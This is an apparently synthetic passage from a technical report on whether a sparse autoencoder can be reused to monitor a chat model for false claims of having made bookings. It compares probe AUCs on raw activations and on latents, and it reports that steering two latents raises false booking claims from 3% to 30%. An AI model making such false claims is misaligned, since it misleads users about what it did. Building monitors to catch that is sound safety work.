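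| FVU and L0, chat model on conversations | 0.29 and 88 (FVU of 0.55 on turn markers) |
| Old labels | 160 of 200 work on web pages, and 130 of those also work on conversations |
| Probes on unfamiliar prompts | AUC of 0.97 on raw activations, 0.71 on latents, 0.94 on error |
| Fine-tuning in two orders | 140 latents rotate, against 90 in a control with an unchanged model; 6 respond to booking claims |

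The FVU and L0 scores are good enough for frozen reuse, except on the turn markers. About a fifth of the labels that worked on web pages fail on conversations, which is tolerable for exploring the model if researchers check each label before relying on it. The frozen SAE is not suitable for this monitor, because probes detect a clear signal in the activations that the latents mostly miss. The two-order fine-tuning suggests that the SAE can learn this signal. Activating two of the six relevant latents raises false booking claims from 3% to 30% of responses, so those latents probably do more than respond to new wording.

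The company should therefore fine-tune the SAE before considering a new one. Smith and colleagues compared fine-tuned SAEs with ones trained from scratch on chat data and found no significant difference in their probe tests. They also tried resetting some latents before fine-tuning, in case these were too specialised to learn new features, but this did not clearly improve the probe results. By default, they recommend fine-tuning a base SAE on a small amount of chat data.

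The two-order check has already produced SAEs fine-tuned on the new model and text, so the company can repeat the probe test on them. If a probe on the latents reaches 0.93, the company can keep the fine-tuned SAE and write new labels for the latents it uses. If the score stays near 0.71 even after longer training, it could train a second SAE on the reconstruction error, as Koriagin and colleagues did for new kinds of text, or train a native SAE.

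The raw probe, at 0.97, would still be a better alarm than the fine-tuned SAE at 0.93, and it takes less compute to run. The SAE would help the company investigate why the alarm went off.
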